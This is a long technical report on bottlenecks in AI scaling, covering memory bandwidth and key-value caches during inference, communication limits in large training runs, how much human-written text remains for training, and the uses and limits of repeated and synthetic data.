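Serving many users together makes better use of the processor, because once a parameter is on the chip, the processor can apply it to every user's next token. With n users, the intensity is 2n FLOP per byte. The corner of the chip's roofline is at 625 FLOP per byte, so memory and arithmetic balance at about 310 users. At that point, each user still gets 80 tokens a second, and the chip produces about 25,000 in total. Beyond 310 or so users, each additional user slows down the others.

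Stored context spoils this calculation. To avoid repeating work, a model keeps intermediate results, called keys and values, for every earlier token of a conversation. The chip must read this key-value cache in full for each new token. Because every conversation has its own cache, serving more users does not spread the cost. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* gives its size, with two bytes for each number:

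$$\text{cache size in bytes} = 2 \times L \times h \times d \times n_{\text{tokens}} \times 2$$

L is the number of layers, h is the number of key-value heads in each layer (units that each store their own keys and values), and d is how many numbers make up one key or value. For Meta's Llama 3 70B, the cache takes up 1.3 gigabytes for a context of about 4,000 tokens and 43 gigabytes for 128,000.

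If the example model has a cache of this size, the GB200 has 86 gigabytes left after storing the parameters, enough for 64 users with 4,000 tokens each. Every step then requires reading all 186 gigabytes, so the chip runs 43 steps a second and produces about 2,750 tokens a second across all users, 11% of what its arithmetic speed would allow. With 128,000 tokens each, only two users fit, and the chip produces 86 tokens a second in total.

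More memory capacity alone cannot restore the balance. Even with room for any number of users, the chip would stay below about 6,000 tokens a second because it must read 1.3 gigabytes of cache for every token. The chip can get close to that limit as part of a larger machine. Nvidia's rack of 72 such chips holds 13.4 terabytes and needs only one copy of the parameters, so it has room for almost 10,000 users. Each chip would then produce about 5,900 tokens a second, before any time lost to communication. Ma and Patterson warn that this lost time matters because the chips exchange small messages very often and each message adds a delay.

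### Faster memory

Faster HBM is the most direct way to reduce the wait. In Ma and Patterson's table, the bandwidth of one stack rises about 24% a year, from 128 gigabytes a second in 2013 to 2,048 in 2026. Nvidia also increased the number of stacks on a chip from four on its V100 to eight on Blackwell and Rubin.

The table below applies the text example to three generations of Nvidia chips. The H100's arithmetic speed comes from *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024). Rubin's bandwidth comes from *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES* (Tom's Hardware), and its arithmetic speed comes from Nvidia.

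| Chip | Terabytes per second | 8-bit FLOP per second | Tokens per second, one user | Arithmetic limit, tokens per second | Users needed for balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 3.35 | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 34 | 10,000 | About 300 |
| GB200 | 8 | 5 × 10¹⁵ | 80 | 25,000 | About 310 |
| Rubin | 22 | 17.5 × 10¹⁵ | 220 | 87,500 | About 400 |

The figures ignore stored context, and the H100 row is only for comparing speeds, since one H100 could not hold the whole model. Memory-bound work did speed up, with a single user served 6.6 times as fast on Rubin as on the H100. But arithmetic speed grew 8.8-fold, so the ratio of arithmetic to bandwidth rose by about a third from 2022 to 2026. At the rates that Gholami and colleagues measured, the ratio would have risen 3.5-fold. By this measure, chip designers have greatly slowed the growth of the gap.

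Memory bandwidth lags further behind arithmetic speed for 4-bit numbers, which the H100's arithmetic units do not support. Rubin performs 5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second in this format. With parameters of half a byte each, the example model would generate 440 tokens a second for one user, but keeping the processor busy would take about 570 users. The GB300, a revision of the GB200, performs 4-bit arithmetic 50% faster with the same memory bandwidth, according to SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*.

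Cerebras and Groq tried to avoid external memory by filling large chips with SRAM, the fast memory used in caches, but language models outgrew it and both companies had to add external DRAM, as Ma and Patterson recount. Groq's chips now have a narrower role in Nvidia's 2026 systems, where they work beside Rubin processors and each kind of chip is suited to a different phase of the work, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*.

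Ma and Patterson recommend high-bandwidth flash, which stacks flash memory the way HBM stacks DRAM. A stack would hold 512 gigabytes instead of HBM's 48 but deliver data at about the same rate, so it would relieve the shortage of capacity more than that of bandwidth. Flash wears out when it is written to often, so it could hold a model's fixed parameters but not its constantly changing key-value cache.

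### Methods that need less data

Developers can also store each number in fewer bits. Cutting the example model from 8 bits per parameter to 4 halves the data per token and doubles the single-user speed to 160 tokens a second. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* describes GPTQ, a method that can compress a model of 175 billion parameters to 3 or 4 bits each in a few GPU-hours, with minimal loss of accuracy. Gholami and colleagues report that 4-bit formats make models up to eight times smaller and faster to respond, but that going below 4 bits is difficult.

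Compressing the intermediate values that pass between layers is harder, because in larger models a few of them are about a hundred times as large as the rest. Shorter numbers also barely change the balance between memory and arithmetic. On the GB200, halving the length of the numbers halves the data but also doubles the arithmetic speed, so the number of users needed for balance stays at about 310.

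Shrinking the key-value cache has brought some of the largest savings. In older designs, each attention head (a unit that compares the current token with earlier ones) has its own keys and values, while in grouped-query attention several heads share one set. The cache for 4,000 tokens takes up 2.1 gigabytes in Llama 2 7B, which uses the older design, and 0.54 gigabytes in Llama 3 8B, which uses grouped-query attention.

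GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and no sharing, needs a 19.3-gigabyte cache for the same context. If the example model had a cache that large, the GB200 could serve four users instead of 64, and its total output would fall from about 2,750 tokens a second to 180. The Chinese company DeepSeek went further by compressing keys and values, which makes the cache roughly ten times smaller than in the older design. *AI+HW 2035* (2026) adds that models can look back over only part of the text, but it still describes running language models as largely memory-bound.

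A sparse mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. Mixtral, for example, has 46.7 billion parameters but uses only 12.9 billion for any one token. When it serves a single user, the processor therefore reads only 28% of the parameters for each token, which could make the model 3.6 times as fast as a dense model of the same size.

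Most of this advantage disappears when the chip serves several users at once. Mixtral picks two of eight experts for each token in each layer. If eight users' tokens choose independently and at random, they need about 90% of the experts at each step. The chip then reads nearly all the parameters, as it would for an ordinary model of the same size, but does much less arithmetic with them. Ma and Patterson conclude that mixture-of-experts designs help training but make memory and communication problems worse when the model runs.

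### Putting idle arithmetic to use

Other methods do extra arithmetic to save memory traffic or space. During training, a program can discard many intermediate results and recalculate them when it needs them. According to Gholami and colleagues, this can cut memory use up to fivefold with only 20% more arithmetic. Arithmetic and memory are partly substitutes here, although in the roofline formula they are fixed complements for any given program.

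Fused attention applies the same idea. Ordinary attention compares every token with every earlier one, writes the resulting table of scores to memory and then reads it back. FlashAttention, which Dao and colleagues published in 2022, processes the table in small blocks that stay on the processor. GPT-2 trained three times as fast with FlashAttention as with earlier software, but BERT-large trained only 15% faster than a previous record. The gains vary because the method speeds up only attention and the rest of the model takes as long as before, as Amdahl's law describes.

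Drafting several tokens at once, known as speculative decoding, helps when a model writes text. A small, fast model proposes the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single reading of its parameters. It keeps the proposals up to the first one it rejects, and then adds one token of its own. If the draft has k tokens and the large model accepts each with probability a, the average number of tokens per reading is:

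$$\frac{1-a^{k+1}}{1-a}$$

With four drafted tokens and an acceptance rate of 80%, speculative decoding produces an average of 3.4 tokens per pass of the large model instead of one. The actual gain in speed is smaller because drafting also takes time. Leviathan and colleagues reported in 2023 that the method made a Google model two to three times as fast without changing its output. It works because the processor would otherwise be idle while waiting for memory. The benefit shrinks when a chip already serves enough users to keep its processor busy, because checking extra tokens then competes with other work.

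This idle arithmetic is an overhang, and drafting uses only a small part of it. *A3C3* (2026) argues that large improvements will require changing how models produce text. Diffusion models, for example, generate a whole passage at once and refine it over several rounds. Ma and Patterson note that this approach increases demand only for computation, which is relatively easy to supply. If such models matched ordinary ones in quality, single users might see a sudden increase in speed. In the GB200 example, the gap between memory and arithmetic is about 310-fold, though each round of refinement would use up some of it.

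### Gradual gains across the industry

So far these methods have not produced an abrupt rise in the total capacity of AI hardware. In March 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the AI chips shipped since 2022 could together move 70 million terabytes a second, and that this total was growing 4.1-fold a year. The growth estimate has a range of 4.0 to 4.5, but this mainly reflects uncertainty about which versions of each chip customers bought.

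Arithmetic capacity grew about 3.3-fold a year, according to Epoch AI, so total bandwidth has at least kept pace. This is surprising because memory had fallen behind for two decades. Bandwidth kept pace partly because manufacturers responded to the bottleneck, as Nvidia did with the H200. Memory can still be the bottleneck, because longer contexts need more bandwidth for the same number of tokens.

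The switch to the H200 shows how slowly a hardware improvement spreads. Epoch AI estimates that the H200 made up around 5% of combined H100 and H200 shipments in the second quarter of 2024, 25% in the third, 55% in the fourth and 85% in early 2025. Its 43% gain in bandwidth took about three quarters to reach most new chips, and the older chips stayed in service. Epoch drew a smooth curve through a handful of public reports, so its estimate could have missed a sharper change within a quarter, but not a jump across the whole stock of chips.

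Epoch's total counts only hardware, so it doesn't include jumps that come from software. A company can start drafting tokens on its existing chips within days, and its users might see text appear twice as fast. Shrinking the key-value cache usually requires a new model, because developers choose the attention design before training. Companies adopt each method at different times, so the effect on the industry is more gradual.

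Ma and Patterson point out that reasoning models write long sequences of intermediate thoughts before answering, and that longer contexts require more memory. Users therefore get some of the improvement as longer reasoning or longer documents rather than as faster text.

Even a large easing of the memory bottleneck would be small compared with normal growth. At 4.1-fold growth a year, a tenfold gain on every chip at once would equal about 20 months of growth, far below the ten-year threshold for a discontinuity. Nvidia promises that Rubin will cut the cost per token tenfold compared with Blackwell. Rubin's memory bandwidth is only 2.75 times Blackwell's, so most of that reduction would have to come from other changes. The reduction would also reach the industry gradually, as companies install the new racks.

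### Moving data between chips in training

Training uses memory more efficiently than text generation because it processes millions of tokens together, but dividing a training run among a very large number of chips reduces that efficiency. Most of the work is multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Multiplying two square matrices with d rows takes about 2d³ FLOP but moves only about 3d² numbers, so smaller matrices have a lower arithmetic intensity. On an H100 with 8-bit numbers, moving the data takes as long as the arithmetic at about 900 rows, and longer than the arithmetic below that. Using more chips leaves each one with smaller matrices to multiply, and the chips also have to exchange their results.

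Developers can divide training among chips by giving each chip different text, different layers of the model, different parts of a layer or different experts. They usually combine several of these methods, because each requires more communication between chips as they rely on it more heavily. The training run for Falcon-180B used 4,096 chips, with the text split 64 ways, the layers eight ways and each layer another eight ways.

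Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated how far this approach could go with H100s in three months of training. They assumed a non-sparse model with about 20 training tokens for each parameter. They counted efficiency as seriously reduced once each chip did less than 80% of the work it could do alone, which happened at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The limit for the older A100 was slightly higher, at 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, because the H100 improved on the A100's processor more than on its memory and links.

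Adding chips beyond this limit still speeds up training, but less than proportionally. In a typical case, efficiency is inversely proportional to the cube root of the number of chips, so eight times as many chips do four times as much work. If the largest training runs keep growing fivefold a year from the size of Grok 4's, they will reach 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in late 2027.

A second limit comes from latency, the minimum delay for each operation or message, however much bandwidth there is. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* derives it from the steps that cannot happen at the same time. A program adjusts a model's parameters after each batch of text. With N parameters, 20N tokens and a batch of B tokens, training takes 20N/B adjustments. Each one passes forward and backward through every layer, with two matrix multiplications per layer in each direction. If every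 multiplication involves a delay, the largest model that developers can train in the available time is:

$$N \leq \frac{t_{\text{train}} \times B}{80 \times n_{\text{layer}} \times t_{\text{latency}}}$$

Epoch assumes three months of training, batches of 4 million tokens, 120 layers and a delay of 9 microseconds. Each adjustment takes at least 4.3 milliseconds, so there is time for about 1.8 billion of them. That allows a model of roughly 400 trillion parameters and a training run of about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. Unlike the efficiency limit, this limit does not change when developers add chips. It depends strongly on the assumptions. Because the required computation grows with the square of the model's size, doubling the training time would allow four times as much computation.

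The simulations also give the largest efficient run for several improvements to a cluster of H100s:

| Improvement | Largest efficient run, FLOP | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 × 10²⁸ | |
| One-tenth of the latency | 1 × 10²⁹ | 5-fold |
| Nvidia's fastest links between all chips | 4 × 10²⁹ | 20-fold |
| Both | 5 × 10³¹ | 2,500-fold |

If the two improvements were independent, they would increase the limit 100-fold. The actual increase is 25 times larger, because each improvement alone soon runs into the other limit. A cut in latency could therefore seem almost worthless for years and become very valuable once better links arrive. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think present technology could cut latency about tenfold at most. According to Epoch, latency has improved more slowly than any other important measure of AI hardware since 2017.

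Better links are already available. Nvidia's fastest links connect only eight chips in the basic simulation, but 72 in the GB200 rack. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimated that specialised networks on sale in 2024 could support efficient runs of about 10³⁰ FLOP. The limit of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP therefore applies to standard H100 clusters and does not rule out the 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP run that Epoch considered feasible by 2030.

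Larger batches would help even more, since they reduce the number of adjustments and give the chips more work in parallel. But beyond a critical size, extra text in a batch barely improves the adjustment. Researchers do not know how quickly this critical size grows with the model. Epoch's basic calculation assumes that it grows with the cube root of the number of parameters. A faster rule from a 2024 study by Zhang and colleagues would raise the efficiency limit to about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP, and one from DeepSeek would raise it to 3 × 10³³. The three estimates differ by a factor of up to 100,000, so they are too uncertain to predict when training will slow down.

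A method that allowed much larger batches could remove the limit very quickly, because it would need no new factories. Training runs would still not grow as suddenly, because at September 2024 rental prices, a run of 10³⁰ FLOP would have cost more than a trillion dollars.

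## The supply of human text for training

A developer with enough chips, memory and electricity for a much larger training run would also need much more text. Demand from AI companies increases the supply of hardware but has little effect on the stock of human writing on the web, which probably grows by no more than about 10% a year.

### Why larger models need more text

Before 2022, developers mostly made their models larger while training them on about the same amount of text. Hoffmann and colleagues tested this practice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) by training over 400 models on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They concluded that developers should double the training text whenever they double the size of a model. They then trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests than the older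 Gopher, which had four times as many parameters but was trained on a quarter of the text with the same amount of computation.

The scaling law from the first section explains this result. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token, so the total computation C is roughly 6ND. With C fixed, a model that is 1% larger must train on about 1% less text. This lowers the model-size term of the loss by α% and raises the data term by β%. The loss is lowest where the two changes cancel:

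$$\alpha\,\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} = \beta\,\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

The two exponents are nearly equal, so the two terms must also stay nearly equal, and model size and text have to grow together. Hoffmann and colleagues found the best ratio to be about 20 tokens per parameter. Gopher and GPT-3 had only one or two, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). If r is the number of tokens per parameter, the text that a run needs is:

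$$D = \sqrt{\frac{r\,C}{6}}$$

A hundred times as much computation therefore requires ten times as much text. At 20 tokens per parameter, a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the size of the largest known run, needs about 41 trillion tokens.

### How much text exists

The best-known estimate of the supply comes from Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?* They put Google's index at about 250 billion web pages. An average page holds around 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes. These central values give 440 trillion tokens. A simulation using the full range of each value gave a median of 510 trillion, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

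Villalobos and colleagues then adjusted for quality and repetition. They judged from filtering experiments that 10 to 40% of web text is good enough to train on. They also counted the supply as three to five times larger because developers can train on the same text several times. With middle values of 20% and about fourfold, 510 trillion tokens becomes roughly 400 trillion. In their summary, they give an adjusted stock of around 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. This figure includes repetition, so the amount of distinct, usable text is closer to 100 trillion tokens.

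The largest training sets held about 10 trillion tokens in 2024 and had been growing by a factor of 2.4 a year. At that rate, they would reach 300 trillion in just under four years. Villalobos and colleagues also considered how fast computation might grow, and gave 2028 as the median date by which the stock would be fully used, with an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032.

Even a large error in the estimated stock would change this date only moderately. If the amount of text used for training grows 2.4-fold a year, a stock ten times as large would last about two and a half years longer. Private messages and closed social networks might raise the raw total to 3,000 trillion tokens, but Villalobos and colleagues calculated that this would delay the limit by only a year and a half. Using private messages would also violate their writers' privacy. Paying people to write is too expensive. Ten million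 people typing eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

The first version of the forecast, in 2022, predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024. It was based on a stock of about 10 trillion tokens, half of which came from curated sources such as books and scientific papers. Later experiments showed that carefully filtered web pages can work better than curated text, which increased the estimated stock fivefold. Evidence that models can learn from repeated text increased it by another factor of two to five. Better methods postponed the expected shortage by four years, although the amount of human-written text had hardly grown.

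Papers from 2026 still cite the 2024 estimate, sometimes loosely. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (Baron, Berman and colleagues, 2026) gives 2026 as the forecast date, though that was only the early end of the estimate's range.

The training sets that companies disclose have grown more slowly than the forecast assumed. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in 2024. In 2025, Alibaba's Qwen 3 used 36 trillion and Meta's Llama 4 Scout 40 trillion, according to the forum post *Slowdown After 2028*. DeepSeek's V4-Pro used 33 trillion in 2026, according to The Decoder. If training sets had grown 2.4-fold a year from Llama 3, they would have reached about 86 trillion tokens by then. The slower growth could mean that good text is already hard to find, but the companies with the largest training runs often keep the size of their training sets secret.

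### How large a run the text can support

At 20 tokens per parameter, 300 trillion tokens are enough to train a model with 15 trillion parameters. Training it would take 6 × 15 trillion × 300 trillion, or about 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Villalobos and colleagues give a higher figure, 5 × 10²⁸, because they use a stock of 400 trillion tokens. The lower figure is 54 times the compute of the largest known run. At the fivefold annual growth that Epoch AI reports, training runs will reach it in early 2028. The run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP that Epoch considered feasible by 2030 would need about 820 trillion tokens, so the stock would have to be in the upper part of the estimated range.

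Developers may reach the limit sooner if they overtrain, which means training a smaller model on more text than the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter prescribes. That ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training computation but ignores the cost of running the model afterwards, so a company with many users can save money by overtraining. Llama 3 70B was trained on about ten times the compute-optimal number of tokens per parameter. Villalobos and colleagues expected fivefold overtraining to exhaust the stock a year earlier, at around 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

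Sparse mixture-of-experts models also need more text. They use only some of their parameters for each token, so the same amount of computation can process more tokens. *Slowdown After 2028* cites measurements suggesting that the best ratio of tokens to active parameters is about three times higher for a model that uses 1/8 of its parameters, and six times higher for one that uses 1/32. The post also starts from 40 tokens per parameter instead of 20, because Meta measured a ratio of 40 for its largest Llama 3 model. The table shows what these ratios mean for a stock of 300 trillion tokens.

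| Type of model | Tokens per active parameter | Run that uses the whole stock, FLOP | Multiple of the largest known run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla rule | 20 | 2.7 × 10²⁸ | 54 |
| Llama 3 measurement | 40 | 1.4 × 10²⁸ | 27 |
| Chinchilla rule, overtrained fivefold | 100 | 5.4 × 10²⁷ | 11 |
| Sparse, one eighth active | 120 | 4.5 × 10²⁷ | 9 |
| Sparse, one thirty-second active | 240 | 2.3 × 10²⁷ | 4.5 |

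DeepSeek's V4-Pro is sparse and overtrained. According to DeepSeek, it has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for each token. It was trained on 33 trillion tokens, or about 670 per active parameter, which is nearly three times the highest ratio in the table. Its training took about 10²⁵ FLOP by the usual formula, a fiftieth of the largest known run. A developer who kept this ratio would use up 300 trillion tokens with a run of about 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

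### The value of repeated text

The estimate of the stock relies on experiments in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023). The experiments covered about 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters and varied how many times the training text was repeated. In one comparison, a model with 8.7 billion parameters was trained on four passes through 44 billion tokens, and another was trained on a single pass through 178 billion. The first model's loss was only 0.5% higher.

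They summarised their results by converting repeated text into an equivalent amount of new text:

$$D' = U\left[1 + R^{*}\left(1 - e^{-R/R^{*}}\right)\right]$$

U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R* is a constant estimated at about 15. Four passes over the text are then worth as much as one pass over 3.7 times as much distinct text, and sixteen passes are worth 10.5 times as much. This multiple never exceeds 16, however often a developer repeats the text.

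This formula overestimates the value of heavy repetition. Under the formula, extra passes eventually become useless, but in practice they can do harm through overfitting, where a model starts to memorise its training text and gets worse at predicting anything else. Muennighoff and colleagues saw overfitting in some of their own runs, including one with 44 passes, but left it out of their formula.

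Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, add a penalty for overfitting. In its simplest form, the penalty is proportional to R × N/U, so it grows with each extra pass and with the ratio of model size to distinct text. They compared their formula with Muennighoff and colleagues' by training the model that was optimal under each, given 500 million distinct tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The optimum was 950 million parameters and seven passes under Muennighoff and colleagues' formula, and 2.2 billion parameters and three passes under the new one. The larger model did better, with a perplexity of 17.7 compared with 19.3. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words that a model is choosing between.

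Researchers disagree about repetition partly because they hold different things constant. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, found that a second pass over the same text was worth 87 to 102% as much as new text in all their main tests. With a fixed collection of text, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to four for one with 2 billion. When the text grew along with the model, the best number hardly changed. Developers who have used up the web would have a fixed collection, so the number of useful passes would shrink as their models grew.

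Chai and Xiong also found that, beyond a certain point, extra computation made results worse. With 500 million distinct tokens, their fitted formula predicted the lowest loss for a model with 164 million parameters and about five passes, and a higher loss for any larger model or additional pass. Of their runs that repeated text and could be compared with a single pass through the same text, about a quarter did worse than the single pass.

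Chai and Xiong used one training recipe throughout, and a better recipe can prevent much of the damage. Their results therefore don't show that progress stops abruptly when text runs out.

### Learning more from the same text

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how much a model could learn from 200 million tokens with unlimited computation. With the usual training method, a model of 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one of 600 million. They corrected this with much stronger weight decay, about 30 times the usual strength for the largest models. Weight decay pulls parameters toward zero during training, which makes it harder for a model to memorise individual passages. With this change, larger models always did better than smaller ones.

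Training several models separately and averaging their predictions, a method known as ensembling, produced larger gains. An ensemble of five models with 1.4 billion parameters each did as well as the usual recipe would have done with 3.75 times as much text. The headline figure of 5.17 times is a projection for infinitely many infinitely large models. For single models with strong weight decay, the gain was 2.09 times in practice and 2.29 times in the projection. The usual recipe already repeats its text, so these gains are in addition to those from repetition.

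If the projected gain applied to the whole web, it would relieve the shortage for about two years, assuming computation grows fivefold a year. The text needed for training grows with the square root of computation, so 5.17 times as much text supports 27 times as much computation.

In these experiments, the method also needs a very large amount of computation to replace text. By the Chinchilla rule, the right model size for 200 million tokens is 10 million parameters. Each of the five models in the ensemble is 140 times as large, and Kim and colleagues' recipe implies about 16 passes over the text, so the ensemble takes about 11,000 times as much computation as one pass with the small model. At the same multiple, training on 100 trillion distinct tokens would take about 3 × 10³¹ FLOP, more than a hundred times what Epoch considered feasible by 2030.

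The compute needed to run the finished model is easier to reduce. Kim and colleagues trained a single 300-million-parameter model partly on text written by an ensemble of eight models of that size. The single model kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage and took an eighth of the compute to run.

Baron and colleagues studied how to get the most from ensembles when computation is limited. Earlier formulas predicted that, with 100 million distinct tokens, the loss would start rising once training exceeded 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ FLOP. When Baron and colleagues adjusted the weight decay and learning rate for each model size and number of passes, and divided computation between larger models, more passes and more ensemble members, the loss kept falling, from 3.27 at 10¹⁹ FLOP to below 3.20 at 10²⁰. The limit implied by the earlier formulas therefore came at least partly from the training recipe.

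Other methods bring smaller savings. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained models on both normal text and copies with random tokens hidden, which had about the same effect as having 1.3 times as much distinct text. Muennighoff and colleagues found that mixing in Python code could double the effective amount of text, even for tasks involving only ordinary language. How much developers use such methods should depend on the price of text. Bryant (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, gives a cost formula under which the Chinchilla ratio is best when text is free, and smaller collections with more passes are better as text becomes expensive.

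### From small experiments to the whole web

Kim and colleagues repeated their experiments with up to 1.6 billion tokens, about 1/60,000 of the web's 100 trillion usable tokens. They expect the gain to stay roughly constant as the amount of text grows, because the loss fell at a similar rate for all their recipes. But they fitted each trend to only four dataset sizes, and the values for the new recipes were projections. They describe the analysis as preliminary.

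Their most striking result is an even less certain guide. When they gave a Llama model further training in mathematics, an ensemble trained on 4 billion tokens did better than a single model trained on 73 billion, which they count as a 17.5-fold saving in data. However, the single model used older training settings, and smaller batches alone closed almost half of the gap between single models trained on the two amounts of text.

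Muennighoff and colleagues worked with up to 178 billion distinct tokens, more than 500 times fewer than the web offers. A reader of *Slowdown After 2028* objects that a huge collection may already explain the same ideas many times in different words, so another pass over it might teach a model less than another pass over a small collection would. Chai and Xiong's results give some reason to doubt this, since the useful number of passes hardly changed when text and model grew together. But their largest model had only 2 billion parameters, so the objection may still hold.

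The experiments are most reliable about the direction of each effect. Several teams using different models and texts found that a second pass over the same text is almost as good as new text, that larger models overfit sooner on a fixed collection, and that stronger weight decay helps. The exact multiples could easily be different at the scale of the web.

### A gradual limit

When text runs out, developers can still train larger models on the same amount of text, but under the Chinchilla formula the benefit is limited. Suppose both exponents are one third, and the model-size and data terms are equal when the text runs out. An infinitely large model would then remove half of the loss that better training can remove. With ample text, a developer could get the same reduction by making both the model and the text eight times as large, which takes 64 times as much computation. Villalobos and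 colleagues find a similar limit, equivalent to about 100 times as much computation.

If computation keeps growing fivefold a year and all of it goes into larger models, progress slows down as follows:

| Years after the text runs out | Growth in computation | Growth with ample text that would give the same loss | Progress that year, in normal years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5-fold | 4-fold | 0.87 |
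| 2 | 25-fold | 11-fold | 0.62 |
| 3 | 125-fold | 21-fold | 0.42 |
| 4 | 625-fold | 33-fold | 0.27 |

Progress would clearly stall, but gradually. It would look almost normal in the first year and be less than half as fast as before by the third. The real decline could be steeper, because Xu and colleagues found that the loss from having too little text grows with model size, whereas the Chinchilla formula treats it as constant. Extra passes over the same text and stronger weight decay would make the decline less steep.

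Different kinds of text will also run out at different times. Filtered web collections in Basque, Punjabi or Slovenian contain only around 100 million tokens each, so developers training models in these languages already face a shortage. Even in English, developers can repeat their best text or add worse text, and they will probably do some of both, which spreads the shortage over several years.

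A new source of text, or a method that needs much less of it, could end such a stall quickly because the computers would already be in place. If this happened after four years in the example, a developer would need 25 times as much text, or its equivalent, to make full use of the 625-fold growth in computation. The next training run would then gain about 1.8 years of normal progress at once. This jump would be noticeable, but it would only return progress to its old trend and would be far below the ten-year threshold for a discontinuity.

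A four-year stall may never happen, because developers have strong reasons to prevent it. In 2024, AI companies spent far less on data than on computation, and Villalobos and colleagues expected this to reverse if text became the bottleneck. They also thought data efficiency might be improving fast enough to make up for the shortage, though they could not measure it separately from other improvements in training.

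## Synthetic data and reinforcement learning as substitutes for human text

AI companies can also respond to a shortage of text by generating training data. OpenAI said in 2024 that it generated 100 billion words a day, according to Nature. That is more than 36 trillion words a year, about as many as training sets contained at the time, so companies can generate enough text. But a model trained only on its own output learns nothing new about the world. Useful synthetic data requires an outside source of information, such as a human document to rewrite or a program that checks whether answers are correct.

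### Rewriting human text

The simplest kind of synthetic data is a rewritten version of an existing page. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. They had a small language model rewrite web pages, either in clear, Wikipedia-like prose or as questions and answers. With larger amounts of data, models trained on one third rewritten text and two thirds ordinary web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times as fast as models trained on web text alone. Training on rewritten text alone was no faster than training on web text, and the best share of rewritten text was about 30%.

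The speed-up is probably smaller for a company that already filters its data. Kang and colleagues compared against unfiltered web text, and they liken rewriting pages in clear prose to aggressive filtering. Most unfiltered text is too poor to train on, so part of the speed-up may come from repairing bad pages. A high share of rewritten text also worked less well for larger models than for smaller ones.

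Rewriting text takes little computation. Text rewritten by a model with 8 billion parameters worked better than text rewritten by one with 3 billion, but a model with 70 billion brought no further improvement. A model with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 billion FLOP to write a token, while training a model with 100 billion parameters takes about 600 billion FLOP per token. Rewriting a token would therefore add less than 3% to the computation needed to train on it.

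Kang and colleagues also had the small model write new textbook chapters around keywords from web pages. When these chapters made up one third of the training text, models with 1 billion parameters overtook those trained on web text alone after about 20 billion tokens. They did worse than the web-only models when the share was two thirds.

### Model collapse

The poor results with textbook text resemble model collapse, a loss of quality in models that train on the output of earlier models. Shumailov and colleagues described it in *The Curse of Recursion* (2023). They trained a small language model on human-written articles, then trained each new model on text generated by the previous one. Later models made more errors and lost the rarer content of the original articles.

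Rare content disappears because each model passes on only a limited sample. Suppose one sentence in 1,000 mentions a certain disease, and each model writes 1,000 sentences for the next. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the disease, in which case neither the next model nor any later one can learn about it. Common topics are almost never lost this way, so the text becomes more uniform with each generation.

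Keeping the original text prevents much of the damage, because the rare sentences stay in the training set. Shumailov and colleagues saw only a minor loss of performance when they kept a tenth of the original data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) found that errors keep growing if developers replace the earlier data with synthetic text, but stay bounded if they add the synthetic text to the earlier data. In the paper's simplified statistical model, the error never exceeds about 1.6 times its initial value.

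AI companies can keep their archives of human text, so they can avoid the collapse over successive generations of models that Shumailov and colleagues produced. Smaller losses are harder to rule out. Kang and colleagues cite a study in which even 1% synthetic text in the training set harmed a model with 124 million parameters. In their own experiments, they found no such harm from rewritten text, but they tested only one generation of models.

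### Checked solutions and artificial sequences

Where the rules are exact, a program can produce correct training examples without a human author. Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry learned to solve geometry problems by training on 100 million synthetic examples, with no human demonstrations, according to Nature. A program drew random figures and worked out what followed from them, so every proof was guaranteed to be correct.

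For problems with known answers, developers can have a strong model write many solutions and keep only the correct ones. Training on these solutions can strengthen one skill while weakening others. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two models on 40,000 mathematical solutions produced this way by a larger model from Alibaba's Qwen family. Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 got worse in every area they tested outside mathematics. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model improved on some knowledge and planning tasks but got worse on many others. It may have done better than Gemma because the solutions came from a model in its own family.

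A more ambitious idea is to begin training on artificial sequences with strict rules, in the hope that the model learns to follow long-range patterns before it sees any language. Some sequences consist of brackets that must close correctly, and others record a grid of cells that changes step by step under a fixed rule. Earlier researchers reported that a 1.6-billion-parameter model reached 5.7% lower perplexity when its training began with 164 million tokens of such grids.

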